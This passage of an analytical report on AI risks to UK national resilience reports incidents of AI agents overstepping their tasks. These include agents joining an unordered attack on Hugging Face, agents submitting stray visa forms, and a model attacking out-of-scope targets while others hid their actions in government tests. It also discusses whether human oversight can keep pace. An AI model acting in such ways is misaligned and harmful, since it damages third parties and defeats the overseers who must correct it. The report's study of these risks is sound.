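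In a later case, Anthropic agents under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk, which cited The New York Times. Twenty bad forms waste a few hours of officials' time, but agents can easily repeat a mistake, and 20,000 forms might have delayed real applicants.

The companies supplied much of the evidence about these incidents. They hold the records of what their agents did and decide how much to publish. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is valuable partly because outsiders rarely get to check a company's account of an incident.

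Britain's AI Security Institute has produced evidence independent of developers' own accounts. According to Eastern Eye, its tests found AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding their actions without being told to. In a set of 122 runs, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. More than nine runs in ten had none, but at least some of the agents that took such actions did so more than once.

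The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were entirely simulated and harmed nobody, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These percentages don't measure how often an agent with its normal safeguards would misbehave. But the comparison is worrying because the more capable model overstepped far more often.

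### What the Institute told the prime minister

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published the AI Security Institute's four-page letter the next day. They were less concerned with the damage agents had already done than with what might follow if AI systems took over more of the work of building AI. Their argument has four steps:

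1. AI companies are using AI for a growing share of the work on their next models.
2. This could speed up progress considerably, perhaps as early as 2027.
3. People's ability to oversee and control AI systems may not improve as quickly.
4. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

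The directors concluded that AI could outpace human oversight unless something changes. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes them as saying that they believed this but "remain highly uncertain". That phrase is not on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, so readers cannot convert it into a percentage. The directors also said only that this "could" happen, which means it might not.

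The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised the caveats. The institute did not know when AI progress would accelerate or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous experimental results without help. Many of the figures also came from the developers' internal assessments.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

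The first step in the institute's argument, that companies are using AI for more of their research, has the most support. Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, did the main part of the work in 26% of its AI research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the research substantially involved AI. Inc. Russia reported that the average OpenAI researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

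These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and heavy use does not guarantee rapid progress, since researchers may discard an agent's work. People still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work its models had led. Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) notes that these companies warn about self-improving AI while working to create it. Appearing close to success may help a firm attract investors.

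Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If AI did a quarter of a project instantly and made no difference to the rest, the project would take three-quarters of the original time, so the team would work about 1.3 times as fast. AI would have to eliminate half of the work to double the speed. The actual speedup could be higher or lower than this calculation suggests, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, but people have to check the tasks that AI leads.

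The institute worries that each gain might speed up the next. The mathematician Irving John Good raised the idea in 1965, when he asked what would happen if a machine became good enough at designing machines to speed up its own development. If a company needed 12 months to build its first generation of AI, and each generation cut the time needed for the next by a fifth, the company would build five generations in about 40 months instead of 60. But if each generation were also a quarter harder to build than the last, the two effects would cancel out and each would still take 12 months. Progress speeds up only if AI's research ability improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

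The share of research that AI leads does not show which effect is stronger. AI leading part of the research is also well short of recursive self-improvement, in which people have little or no involvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses how to tell the two apart, which matters to any government that wants to set a limit. Anthropic has not recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. The second step is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak so far.

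### Can oversight keep up?

The institute's concern about oversight applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect later models.

OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly this problem can grow. At the start of 2026, a researcher who directed four hours of agent work a day could have spent two hours reviewing each hour of it. By the autumn, the same researcher had nearly 48 hours of agent work a day to supervise, which left about ten minutes to review each hour, even if they did nothing else all day. Nobody reviews everything an assistant does, and much routine work does not need review.

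AI could also make oversight faster. An automated checker can read every line an agent writes and alert a person only to the suspicious parts. This is the best reason to think oversight might keep pace, but it depends on whether the checker catches what a careful person would. A checker built from the same model as the agent might share its blind spots. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published a report on how well today's oversight methods would hold up as capabilities advance and how they could degrade.

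The 2026 incidents show that oversight was already falling short. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July concerned tests dating back to April. Both companies have unusually skilled staff and strong reasons to watch their agents closely. Governments see even less, since, according to the institute, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some of them.

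The fourth step, about the limits of current safety techniques, depends partly on who has the burden of proof. The institute's standard is that there should be reliable evidence that the techniques will work. That is reasonable for systems that could do great damage, just as engineers have to show that a bridge is safe before it opens. A lack of such evidence does not show that the techniques will fail, though, and they can improve a lot. In tests described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get round one model's defences against biological misuse as another's. However, those defences stop a hostile user from getting help, and have little to do with whether an agent will stay within its task.

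In the week of the letter, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build that model's successors, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), which drew on Reuters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Anthropic was also delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. These delays suggest that the company takes the danger seriously enough to make some sacrifice. But two weeks is a short time to examine a new system, given that the company's earlier incidents took longer than that to come to light.

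### Faulty tests and responsible companies

A sceptic could blame most of these incidents on careless testing. Anthropic said that its tests were misconfigured. The OpenAI agents were in an exercise that measured hacking, so their hacking is not surprising. Testers also often remove safeguards to see everything a model can do. An office worker who asks an agent to book a train would be using a different product in a very different setting.

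This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory figures to everyday use. But a misconfigured test explains only how an agent could reach the outside world, not why about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. Astra also attacked targets outside the scope of its task in the institute's simulations. Configuration mistakes are common enough that attackers use automated tools to search for them, and a small company that installs an agent is unlikely to be more careful than the firm that built it.

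Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, raised a different objection in October 2026. He rejected the idea that a company could escape blame because its AI system had acted autonomously. Referring to products that hack into government or private websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. On this view, talk of AI "going rogue" draws attention away from the people who decided to build and run it.

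Clayton is right that a machine's autonomy should not excuse its maker, and holding companies responsible gives them a reason to test more carefully. Robert Morris did not mean to damage thousands of computers in 1988, but an American court convicted him anyway. The conviction established who was to blame, but the harm was still unintended and the computers were not restored any sooner. Holding companies responsible works best when investigators can trace an incident and the company can afford to repair the damage. It would help little after a long national blackout, or if nobody could switch off the system that had caused it.

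Governments can therefore accept Clayton's position and still plan for dangers from AI itself. Similarly, a transport ministry can hold an airline liable for crashes and also train rescue crews.

### From an incident to a national emergency

Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 incidents stopped an essential service. Several other things would have to go wrong for an overstepping agent to disrupt a whole country.

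The agent would need access to something that people cannot do without for long. Hugging Face matters to software developers, but few people would be in danger if it closed for a week. Many more would be in danger if a system that pays benefits, runs hospital records or controls a power station stopped for that long. The Medicare case shows that agents can reach public services, although a public website is usually separate from the systems that keep the service running.

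People would also have to notice the agent too late. An agent caught after ten minutes may have altered a few records, while one undetected for a week could have altered millions. The damage might continue after the agent has gone. If a hospital cannot tell which prescriptions an agent changed, its staff may have to check every patient's medicines by hand. The shutdown at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was a precaution, and managers who suspected that an agent was loose in their network might do the same. Good backups and clear records of everything an agent does would shorten such an interruption, even without improvements to the model.

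A fault in one hospital's agent is a local problem, but a developer may supply the same model to thousands of organisations, and a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances could affect many of them on the same day. The Hugging Face attack also raises the possibility that agents will draw one another into harmful behaviour, though those agents were all working for one company on the same test. It is uncertain whether agents with different owners and tasks would do the same.

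A country could suffer a serious emergency from AI agents even if people stopped them within a day. The conditions that British officials listed in 2023 for an existential threat are much harder to meet, and no public evidence shows an AI system keeping control of critical systems while people tried to shut it down. The institute's letter is about the chance that future systems will be able to do this before anyone knows how to prevent it.

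The simplest protection with today's agents is that the developer can usually switch off a faulty model for everyone. But if hospitals, banks and government offices relied on that model for their daily work, they would all lose it at once.

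## What risk comes from depending on automated systems and a few suppliers?

Services that rely on one AI model can lose it through an attack, a software fault or a government order, as well as through a deliberate shutdown. Officials and financial regulators therefore worry about dependence itself, which takes four main forms:

- Many services share one AI model or cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power and storage over the internet), so they fail together.
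- An organisation loses the staff or the skill to do the work by hand.
- People trust automated results without checking them properly.
- A country relies on foreign suppliers that another government can restrict.

Ordinary software has already caused thousands of organisations to fail at once. Much less evidence exists about how far essential services depend on AI.

### Ten services and one supplier

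Suppose a city has ten essential services, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more services fail on the same day is about 2.4 in 100 million, or about one day in 113,000 years. If all ten rely on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, and cannot run without it, they all fail together three to four days a year.

| | Ten independent services | Ten services with one supplier |
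|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.0000024% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and the city has more days without any failures when the hospitals share a supplier. A hospital manager would see no difference in the hospital's own record. But ambulances can take patients to another hospital only if the others are still working, so a failure at every hospital at once leaves them with nowhere to go.

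Most real services fall between these extremes. Hospitals with separate suppliers can lose power in the same storm, and a cloud company's data centres rarely all fail together. A backup also makes simultaneous failures much rarer. If the ten services could switch instantly to a second supplier that failed independently on 1% of days, they would all go down together about once in 27 years.

With AI, a second supplier may offer less protection, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Buying from two AI companies therefore protects a hospital if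 one goes offline, but gives it less protection against bad advice.

### Two outages that AI did not cause

On 19 July 2024 the American firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Even so, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many family doctors in England could not open patient records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but engineers had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took some organisations days.

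On 20 October 2025, two parts of an automated system in Virginia run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database. The system could not correct the mistake, so engineers had to fix it. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected Lloyds Bank customers and the British tax authority's website.

An AI developer that updates a model for all its customers could spread a fault just as widely. Recovery might be faster, because most customers use the model over the internet and the developer can restore the old version centrally. Staff who use AI only to speed up their work can also carry on more slowly without it, which they could not do when their computers crashed. But the fault might be harder to notice than a crash, because a model that has become worse at reading X-rays may go on producing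 confident reports for weeks.

CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to improve security, so the Five Eyes agencies' advice to install fixes faster carries its own risk. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that in July the Bank of England said it expected better AI to make financial firms update their software more often, and noted that updates can themselves cause disruption. A firm can try each update on a few machines first, but its other machines then stay exposed for longer.

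### Dependence in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers dependence in two entries, separate from the one on AI. In the entry on digital platforms, officials wrote that power grids and traffic systems rely deeply on these platforms, and that disruption could lead to "catastrophic failures". But their evidence was mostly about consumers, such as how many adults use the internet and how much they buy online, and they didn't estimate how long a power grid could run without a platform. The measures they listed concern competition, data protection, online safety, AI adoption and digital skills, and would do little to keep a service running during an outage.

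The other entry concerns dominant technology companies. Officials reported that two firms controlled 70–90% of the British cloud market in 2023, and that customers may find it hard to switch. They warned that this concentration increases the risks from cyberattacks, including for critical national infrastructure. They also noted that dominant firms have more money to develop AI models, which concentrates AI risks in the same few companies.

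The market share shows that many British organisations have the same supplier, but how many would fail together also depends on which data centres they use and whether they have backups. Officials published no figures on either.

### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that AI agents and freely downloadable models had become more sophisticated since July. It warned that this was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and providers were connecting financial firms more closely. It also cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control.

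A computer failure at a bank can quickly leave it short of cash. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that an outage can stop firms from making payments or handing over the collateral that secures their debts. Customers may then lose confidence and withdraw money, which leaves the bank weaker when the next problem comes.

The committee has also considered AI companies as a possible point of failure. According to UK Finance, it warned that a security breach or precautionary shutdown at a shared provider could disrupt many firms at once. The precautionary shutdown at the Department for Work and Pensions affected the department's own services, but one at an AI company would also affect customers whose own systems had no problem.

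Markets could suffer even if every system worked properly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information. If they all sold the same asset, its price would fall, which might prompt more selling. On 6 May 2010, trading by ordinary software contributed to a similar sudden crash in American share prices. Prices largely recovered within the hour, and exchanges have since strengthened the rules that pause trading after a sharp fall.

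The Bank was also concerned about how AI is financed. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that large data-centre companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Investors could lose heavily if AI earned less than they expected, even if the technology was safe. If an indebted AI company collapsed, its customers might lose a service they relied on just as its lenders lost their money.

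These are warnings about what could happen. The Bank judged in the same November report that the British financial system had so far been resilient, but it cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. He told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Board had found in October 2025 that most financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms used AI.

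### How much do essential services rely on AI?

Some of the best British figures come from a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. Most relied on contracts and assurances from the supplier.

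The most important systems were about 7% of those firms reported, down from 16% in 2024, although there were more of them. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems. These figures suggest that a few large firms use AI heavily while many others use it very little.

Many firms also use the same few suppliers. In the previous edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. Firms' choice of models was more varied, but different models may run on the same cloud, so an outage there could still stop several of them.

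It is much less clear how heavily firms outside finance depend on AI. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey which found that 16% of firms across the economy had adopted AI. The Bank's own survey had found that about 75% of financial firms had. A firm that uses AI only to draft emails counts as an adopter, even though an outage would barely affect it. Neither percentage measures how long a hospital, water company or bank could keep working without AI, which matters more for public safety.

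The government has not promised to fill this gap. In March 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about Britain's reliance on foreign technology. Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach* reports that Narayan did not say whether ministers would monitor public services' dependence on foreign cloud companies.

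### Misplaced trust and lost skill

An automated system can do serious harm while it is still running. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Prosecutors and courts believed the system's reports of missing money. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which was very hard for a person running a post office to do.

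Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%. Human review can therefore catch fewer errors than expected, because the reviewer may not form an independent opinion.

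People may also get worse at a task that AI helps them do. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the result suggests that doctors who are used to working with AI may miss more growths during an outage.

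Even skilled workers cannot take over if there are too few of them. Suppose an automated system handles the 10,000 benefit claims that arrive each day, and the office has kept 50 clerks who can each process 40 a day. In a five-day outage, the clerks would process 10,000 claims and leave 40,000 waiting. If the restored system could handle 12,000 claims a day, it would need 20 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new claims. Payments would be late for 25 days in total, counting the outage.

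AI agents make human supervision harder because they act quickly. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every action "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail. A bank could still require approval for large payments and let agents handle small ones. But it would have to decide in advance which actions were dangerous, and many small payments made without approval can add up to a large loss.

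### Suppliers under another government's control

A supplier can also stop serving a country for political reasons. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied stopping its services to the court. A US order has also cut foreign users' access to Anthropic's frontier AI models.

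In March 2026 an MP asked the Ministry of Defence about the strategic risks of frontier AI being concentrated in a few countries overseas. The defence minister, Luke Pollard (2026), replied in *National Security* that this "raises challenges" in balancing the capabilities Britain wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need". Freedom of action here means being able to use a system even when a foreign supplier or its government doesn't want Britain to.

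UK Defence Journal reported the answer as a warning of strategic risks to Britain's security, which is stronger than what Pollard wrote. He did not name a country or a military system, or estimate how likely an interruption was. He said the government managed the issue by working with trusted allies and industry and by investing at home. Cooperation with allies works well against a hostile supplier, but it offers less protection if access is restricted by an ally such as the United States, whose companies provide most frontier models.

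In June 2026 the Commons science committee called reliance on a few American providers a "clear vulnerability", according to Rowe's *MPs warn reliance on Palantir creates 'unacceptable point of weakness' in UK*. The committee wanted the National Health Service to use a 2027 break clause to end its data contract with Palantir, an American software company, and either build a replacement or find a British one. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* reports that Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, was concerned that the National Risk Register contained too little about foreign governments using legal powers to cut off digital services.

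Ministers replied that Britain would build up its own capacity while continuing to buy from trusted international suppliers. According to Narayan, they choose suppliers for value, security and performance rather than nationality. Buying from abroad gives Britain better AI now than it could build alone, but a foreign government can cut off access. A British supplier would remove that danger, but if every hospital used it, a single failure could still affect them all.

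### The case for automation and large suppliers

An organisation that avoids AI still makes human errors. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists who used AI detected 29% more breast cancers than those who worked without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Because the trial assigned women at random, it is stronger evidence of AI's overall effect in screening than a laboratory test with deliberately wrong suggestions. But if hospitals employ fewer radiologists because there is less work, they will have fewer people to read scans when the system fails.

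A large cloud company can also afford security teams and spare data centres that a small hospital cannot. Suppose the shared supplier in the earlier example fails on 0.1% of days instead of 1%. Each service then has a tenth as many failures, but all ten still go down together about once every three years. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for services that can cope with a day's outage. For emergency telephone lines, a government has good reason to pay for a second system.

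British regulators have accepted that financial firms will continue to use large suppliers. The Treasury has designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which lets regulators oversee the resilience of their services to the financial system. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Wraight quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warning that when the same providers serve thousands of firms, one failure can "reverberate across the financial system". Banks are still responsible for their own backup plans, but they depend on the supplier to fix a fault in its service.

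Oversight will not prevent every failure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and people have little time to react. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, because they act fast and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex. The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and airlines have become much safer despite running complex systems.

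Jackson recommends preparing to recover from accidents as well as trying to prevent them. A hospital can do this by keeping printed records of urgent cases, training staff to work without AI, and occasionally switching the system off to check that they can. This takes money and staff time every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

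## Could AI destabilise a society without an attack or a failure?

AI could work as intended and still leave a country poorer, angrier or less able to agree on what is true. Printed records and spare staff, which can keep a hospital running when its AI system fails, offer no protection against this. Officials worry that AI could take people's jobs and weaken their trust in government, that fake images could make people doubt real warnings, and that rival states could rush AI into their armed forces. Economists have good data on jobs, but the evidence for the later steps from job losses to disorder is much weaker.

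### Jobs, tax and mistrust in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* says that automating office work could "lower income tax yields as fewer people are in employment". It also says that false material made with AI could deepen mistrust of the state, the press and technology firms, "especially among those affected by job losses". The entry on AI does not mention unrest.

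Officials cited a 2023 Department for Education study to support their claim that repetitive work, such as some jobs in finance and insurance, is especially easy to automate. They cited nothing for the effect on tax or for the link between job losses and mistrust. Both are plausible, but the document does not show that either is true. The passage on mistrust comes from the forward-looking part of the entry, which officials based on scenarios and workshops.

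Automation's effect on tax revenue depends partly on who receives the money it saves. If a British firm uses AI to replace an employee who earns £40,000 a year, the government loses about £12,900 a year in income tax and national insurance, including the employer's contribution. But if the firm keeps the roughly £45,250 it saves as profit, it pays about £11,300 more in corporation tax at the main rate of 25%. If half of the saving goes to an AI supplier that pays its tax abroad, the firm pays only about £5,700 more, and the government is about £7,300 worse off before it pays the former employee any benefits. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad therefore stands to lose more tax revenue.

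### What has happened to jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no evidence of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

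Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and older workers show nothing comparable. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to help with them.

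*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, found a similar pattern. Employment of workers in their early twenties fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

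The main rival explanation is remote work. Software developers and management consultants are highly exposed to AI, but they can also work from home, where managers may find it harder to supervise and teach beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested both explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were analysed together, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

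The timing partly supports this explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for remote work, and the gap continued to widen in 2026. Remote work also does not explain why the declines were mainly in jobs where AI replaces tasks. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out strong effects from AI.

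Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment instead and found no spike among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. The rate was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter. That was higher than a year earlier, but within the 6.3% to 7.8% range that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for summers since 2022.

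The payroll and unemployment findings can both be right. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an occupation exposed to AI is lower, but unemployment is no higher. That may set back the graduate's career but has only a small effect on tax revenue. So far, any harm from AI has fallen on a small part of the workforce, and the broad fall in employment that would threaten the tax base has not appeared.

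### From lost work to political anger

Machines that replaced workers have contributed to unrest before. In the early 1830s, English farm labourers rioted and destroyed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that parishes with more of these machines had more riots and that the machines were an important cause. There was less unrest where people could find other work. But those labourers had no vote and little help beyond parish relief, so their reaction is a poor guide to how a laid-off office worker would behave today.

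More recently, automation has increased support for the radical right in western Europe, as Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. Voting for a radical party can change a country a great deal, but it is not disorder.

Lower tax revenue could also lead to unrest if governments responded by cutting services. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) found that between 1919 and 2008, European countries had more riots, demonstrations and other unrest after spending cuts. A government that lost income tax because of AI could borrow or tax something else instead of cutting services.

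Research on AI itself has mostly measured attitudes. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged on technology, which suggests withdrawal more than revolt. Experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States indicated that the belief itself causes some of this dissatisfaction. Granulo notes in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that AI's actual effect on employment was still limited, so people need not have lost a job to feel this way.

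*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. One worker in five said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. These answers suggest that welfare payments could protect people's incomes and still leave many of them aggrieved. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. A single survey cannot show whether fear of AI makes people distrust politics or whether distrustful people are more likely to fear AI.

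Anger about AI can also lead to ordinary political demands. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected a range of economic harms from AI, and people who saw it as replacing workers tended to favour taxing and regulating it. A government that met some of those demands might reduce the anger before it became dangerous.

These studies give some support to the British officials' concern about mistrust, but they deal more with people's beliefs about AI than with actual job losses. They do not show that AI has caused unrest.

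### When people doubt real information

Fake recordings can deceive people, as in the frauds described earlier. If fakes became common enough, people might also stop believing genuine recordings and official notices. That would matter most in an emergency. For example, residents who dismissed a real video of a burst dam as AI-generated might stay at home until it was too late to leave.

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain a fake video of Barack Obama. Only about one in six believed it, but a third were unsure, and this group trusted news on social media less. The researchers measured trust immediately after a single video, so the result does not show whether the doubt lasted or would extend to an official warning.

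Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling real evidence fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) found that this helped politicians recover support after a written report of a scandal, but not after video of one. The experiments predate today's video generators, which may have made such claims more believable.

Public trust in news has been stable recently. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across dozens of countries trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the previous two years, although 58% worried about telling true from false online. Trust in news is only a rough guide to whether people would obey an evacuation order, because they may also hear the order from a neighbour or a police officer.

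A fake image can disrupt a service even if people believe it only briefly. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in north-west England, Network Rail stopped trains over a bridge in Lancaster because a picture, probably made with AI, appeared to show serious damage. Staff inspected the bridge and found it sound, but the hoax delayed 32 trains. In a major disaster, a similar hoax might keep staff from inspecting a bridge that was actually damaged.

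Government efforts to reduce this doubt can also increase it. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checking and media literacy lessons in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). People became less likely to believe false claims but also more sceptical of true ones. A general warning that any video might be fake could have the same effect. Officials could instead tell people in advance where they will publish emergency instructions and how to check them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends stronger protocols for communicating in a crisis.

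### Rivalry between states

A government that expects its rival to gain an advantage from AI may deploy a system before engineers have tested it properly. In a crisis, leaders could then feel pressure to respond to fast automated analysis before they have time to question it.

British officials' warning about an AI arms race concerned international agreement on misuse, not accidental war. They cited a 2024 government announcement headlined "UK and its allies must stay one step ahead in new AI arms race". The announcement shows that ministers were willing to compete in such a race, but it is not independent evidence of the race's effects.

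In a January 2026 strategy for the US military's use of AI, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the US intelligence agencies' assessment two months later, which was cautious about military AI. Neither document shows that haste has already caused an accident.

Researchers have tested how AI models behave in simulated conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models ran fictional countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in nuclear attacks. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

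These results are a good reason not to give a language model command of nuclear weapons, but no government has announced a plan to do so. A model's choices in a game also have no real consequences, and they depend on the rules and instructions the researcher writes. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models more closely with people by giving both the models and more than 100 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and how readily the models chose force varied with the model and its instructions. An officer who relied on a model's advice might therefore get a different recommendation after a routine software update.

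Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers the final order but not the automated reports a leader may read beforehand. In 1983 a Soviet computer system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. If AI shortened the time to decide in a similar crisis, a person could still make the final decision but would have less chance to notice a mistake.

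### Security policy or social policy?

Unemployment and mistrust are less obviously security matters than nuclear escalation is. Whether they belong in security documents depends partly on what a government would do differently if they were included.

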